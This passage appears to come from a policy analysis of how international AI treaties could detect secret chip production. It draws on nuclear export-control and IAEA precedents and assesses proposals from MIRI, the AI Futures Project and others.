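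These numbers are weak evidence of whether Iran obeyed the rule, because the channel would have been just as little used if Iran had been buying elsewhere. From 2019 Iran was installing advanced centrifuges beyond the deal's limits. Governments were very unlikely to approve carbon fibre for these machines, so any fibre Iran imported for them almost certainly came by another route.

When someone alleged a purchase outside the channel, the UN Secretariat asked for clarification. The country that made the item then told the Security Council whether the item's specifications were high enough to need approval. According to the Washington Institute, no outside body checked the answer. The main source of information was therefore a government that had ignored the sale or never noticed it.

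Under the Iran deal, importing controlled goods without approval was a violation whatever their purpose, so nobody had to prove what the goods were for. Dutch prosecutors had failed to prove this about Pakistan's steel tubes. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule for chip tools. Having an unregistered lithography machine would then be a violation even if its owner said it was for making car chips.

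The return of UN sanctions in September 2025 ended the channel, a few weeks before it was due to expire.

### What the IAEA learns from trade records

The Libyan case showed the IAEA that it had no tools for following procurement networks across borders. The agency set up a trade analysis unit in November 2004. Tarvainen, who headed the unit, explained in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that a state with a secret programme has to buy sensitive goods on the open market and so leaves traces.

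In 2006 the unit began asking governments to report refused exports and enquiries that companies had turned down. By the end of 2007 it had contacted about 20 states, and several were providing information. The IAEA's staff had wanted its board to ask every member for such reports, but the committee that considered the idea could not agree on a recommendation, so reporting stayed voluntary. In 2009 the agency still did not regularly receive the notices of refused exports that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group send one another.

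The analysts also compare states' declarations with public trade records, such as the UN's trade database. They look for mismatches in quantities, dates, names and addresses, according to Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*. They routinely monitor uranium and reactor parts, and look into other goods, including carbon fibre and pressure transducers, case by case. If something does not match, the agency can question the state or send inspectors. The unit produced about 90 reports in 2017, according to Baute and Ardhammar's *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (2018).

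The number of reports does not show how often trade analysis exposes anything. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. Its own routine methods did not start any of the four investigations. But nearly all these cases were in states that had not accepted the IAEA's stronger inspection rules, and the agency reveals little about how it picks its targets, so trade analysis may have contributed more than the record shows.

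Trade records have helped investigators once a site was known. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, the IAEA asked about material that Syria had obtained. Syria said it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration.

Chip tools would be easier to find in trade data than centrifuge parts. Customs services have a separate heading for machines that make chips and flat screens, while they classify a pressure gauge for a centrifuge plant with gauges for every other use. But trade databases record only goods that cross a border, so a Chinese toolmaker's sale of an etcher to a Chinese fab would not appear in them.

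### What the AI proposals would monitor

Baker sketches how inspectors could verify an agreement that requires states to register all advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Baker offers it as a test of feasibility, not a policy recommendation. A state could make unregistered chips in three ways.

| Way of making chips secretly | Monitoring in Baker's sketch | What purchases might reveal |
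|---|---|---|
| A declared fab makes more chips than it reports | Instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on everything that leaves the site | Too many wafers, gases or chemicals |
| A declared fab contains undeclared machines | Inspections, checks for secret rooms, checks on goods going in and out | Extra machines and parts, especially if inspectors watch the main toolmakers |
| A fab is itself undeclared | Tips, interviews and monitoring of suppliers | Orders with no declared destination |

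Some of this has a good precedent in a 1987 missile treaty, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant and checked what left it. Baker would also have inspectors watch chip-making machines being scrapped, because a state could report a machine as destroyed and keep it.

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers think that building superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. It would also track new chips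 from the factory and control exports of what is needed to make them.

The notes to a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest that monitoring start with high-bandwidth memory, the fabrication of processor dies, and the later steps of packaging, testing and building servers, along with inputs such as EUV machines. The draft would presume approval for sales of AI chips between members but not for sales of the machines that make them, because chips last only a few years, whereas a country could join, use the machines to build up a chip industry and then leave.

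The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the group thinks the United States and China should handle advanced AI. Under this plan, called Plan A, the two countries take joint control of new chip production, find the existing chips, and move them into data centres that both can audit. AI then keeps improving at an agreed pace, whereas MIRI's agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until people knew how to make it safe.

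### What the proposals argue and what they assume

All the proposals depend on the chip supply chain being narrow, which is well supported. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines. According to the notes to the draft treaty, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process generation that most AI chips use.

The notes then conclude that the chain would be "hard to clandestinely replicate". Libya's missing rotors and the Shenzhen team's missing mirrors support this conclusion for a state that starts with nothing, but it does not follow for a state that already has fabs and hundreds of lithography machines and is willing to use older chips. It also does not follow far into the future, since Scher and colleagues themselves warn that supply bottlenecks are likely to loosen the longer an agreement takes.

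Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies most heavily on there being no secret chip production. It proposes finding hidden computing power mainly by tracking chips from the factory, because secret data centres may be hard to detect and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. If a party can make chips that nobody counts, tracking the counted ones gives false confidence. Scher and Thiergart take the threat seriously and assume a violator with a state's resources. Their view that covertly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult is reasonable, but nobody has tested it against a country with China's existing equipment.

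Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says new chips would be easy to control because only a few firms and factories are involved. The two governments would tell them to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check. That works for TSMC, but at SMIC other parties would suspect the same government that gives the order, and auditors would visit only the factories they had been told about.

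Baker gives the most detailed argument and counts at least five layers of defence against large-scale use of secret chips. The list of ways to cheat looks complete, because a secret chip must come either from secret production or from diversion. But the layers are not fully independent, because inspections, cameras, gate checks and instruments all need the host state's permission. Iran showed in 2022 how quickly a state can withdraw it.

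According to Baker, inspectors of AI chips would also have no obvious equivalent to the sampling for uranium particles that exposed Iran's imported centrifuge parts.

### When the toolmakers belong to the inspected state

Suppliers have exposed several buyers by reporting them. Carpenter Technology reported Pervez, and Perkin-Elmer and Fairchild reported Maluta. These companies sold costly products to few customers, and their government wanted to stop the sales. ASML fits that description even better. A newcomer to chipmaking would probably deal with such a company early.

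The method fails when the supplier answers to the government that is violating the agreement. No Chinese toolmaker is likely to tell foreign inspectors about an order that its own government wants to hide. Chinese toolmakers are also winning more of their home market, and export controls have sped this up. According to American Affairs, Chinese fabs were reluctant to use inferior domestic tools until the American rules of October 2022 pushed them to. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in export controls, because fewer countries then have AI chips and fewer governments must cooperate. But the same controls are moving toolmaking into one of the countries that an agreement would most need to inspect.

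Inspectors could treat toolmakers as declared sites and count the machines they build. Under the Iran deal, the IAEA did this at centrifuge workshops until Iran removed the monitoring equipment. Chip tools are larger than centrifuge rotors and far fewer, so a count should be easier to keep. Inspectors could also track the parts that Chinese toolmakers still buy abroad, such as lenses, for as long as the toolmakers need to import them.

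Equipment China already owns is a bigger gap. An agreement would need an opening inventory, in which foreign toolmakers handed over their sales records and inspectors looked for each machine. ASML already keeps such a count for its EUV machines. Older and cheaper tools will have changed hands more often, and inspectors would have to decide how many missing machines they could accept as bad record-keeping.

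### Hiding chips in a declared fab's yield

Even perfect records of tools and materials could miss secret production at a known fab. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* uses a conservative figure of 45,000 wafers a month for SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below. The hidden fab imagined earlier would make 1,000 wafers a month, about 2 percent of that. Inspectors would struggle to notice a 2 percent difference in gas and chemical purchases, since a fab's consumption varies with the product and with how well the machines are running.

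A state could also hide chips by underreporting how many of them work, which takes no extra material. Suppose 12 of every 100 processors that a fab prints work, and the fab reports 10. It would hide a sixth of its output, and its orders for wafers, gases and photoresist would still match the report. Outside estimates of the working share of Huawei's AI chips run from 5 to 20 percent, so inspectors would have no firm figure to check the report against.

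Inspectors would need to count chips where the fab tests them, which is one reason to monitor testing and packaging, as the draft treaty's notes suggest. Counting memory stacks would also help.

### How much hidden computing power matters

How good purchase monitoring has to be depends on what the agreement forbids. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations for a training run in about 23 days. Even if only 5 percent of its processors worked, the hidden fab in the earlier example would make 1,000 working ones about every ten days, assuming each matched an H100. MIRI's researchers deliberately set the limit low, and several 2025 AI models had already passed it, so one such run would not be a catastrophe. But monitors would have to catch very small fabs to enforce the agreement.

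Plan A can tolerate more cheating because the declared AI systems would keep improving and stay far ahead of a small secret project. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

The group's central estimate of 1.5 million diverted H100-equivalents does not account for the chance of discovery. That would be under 1 percent of the world's stock, which the scenario puts at about 200 million by early 2029. In the storyline the group wrote, the secret project has only about 500,000. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

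As a rough check, Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's computing power, twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two figures measure different things, since many smuggled chips may be in data centres that a search would find. But the AI Futures Project assumes that the United States searches competently, and American export enforcement has often been slow.

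These estimates cover chips that exist when an agreement starts. The small hidden fab would take 10 to 42 years to make 1.5 million processors, so diverted chips would probably be the larger danger for the first decade. Watching tool purchases would matter more in an agreement meant to last for decades, as MIRI's might.

### Informants and the right to inspect

People who know about a secret project can report it even when its purchases look ordinary. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and to help check chip production as well as AI development. Scher and colleagues include whistleblowers among the ways of finding hidden chips, and Baker would give inspectors broad powers to interview staff. CNAS (2025) suggested that the US Congress authorise a whistleblower measure on chip smuggling, and that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies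 set up a joint team to analyse leads.

The cases support the idea that somebody will talk, as informants did about Bruchhausen's network, Slebos and the Shenzhen machine. But officials did not investigate the first tips about Bruchhausen and Slebos, and a dealer who reported another of Slebos's orders was himself put on trial. An AI agreement would need an office required to act on reports and a way to protect informants. Informants would be hardest to protect in a state where the project is a government secret and the police can reach their families.

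Inspectors also need the right to visit undeclared sites. The IAEA's original rules concentrated on declared sites, and Baker found that inspections under those rules repeatedly failed to reveal undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to a bomb under those rules, governments negotiated stronger ones that made it much easier to investigate a suspected site. The older rules allowed special inspections, but in practice the IAEA needed credible evidence of a violation before it would demand one. It did not use that power in Syria, even after Israel had bombed the suspected site.
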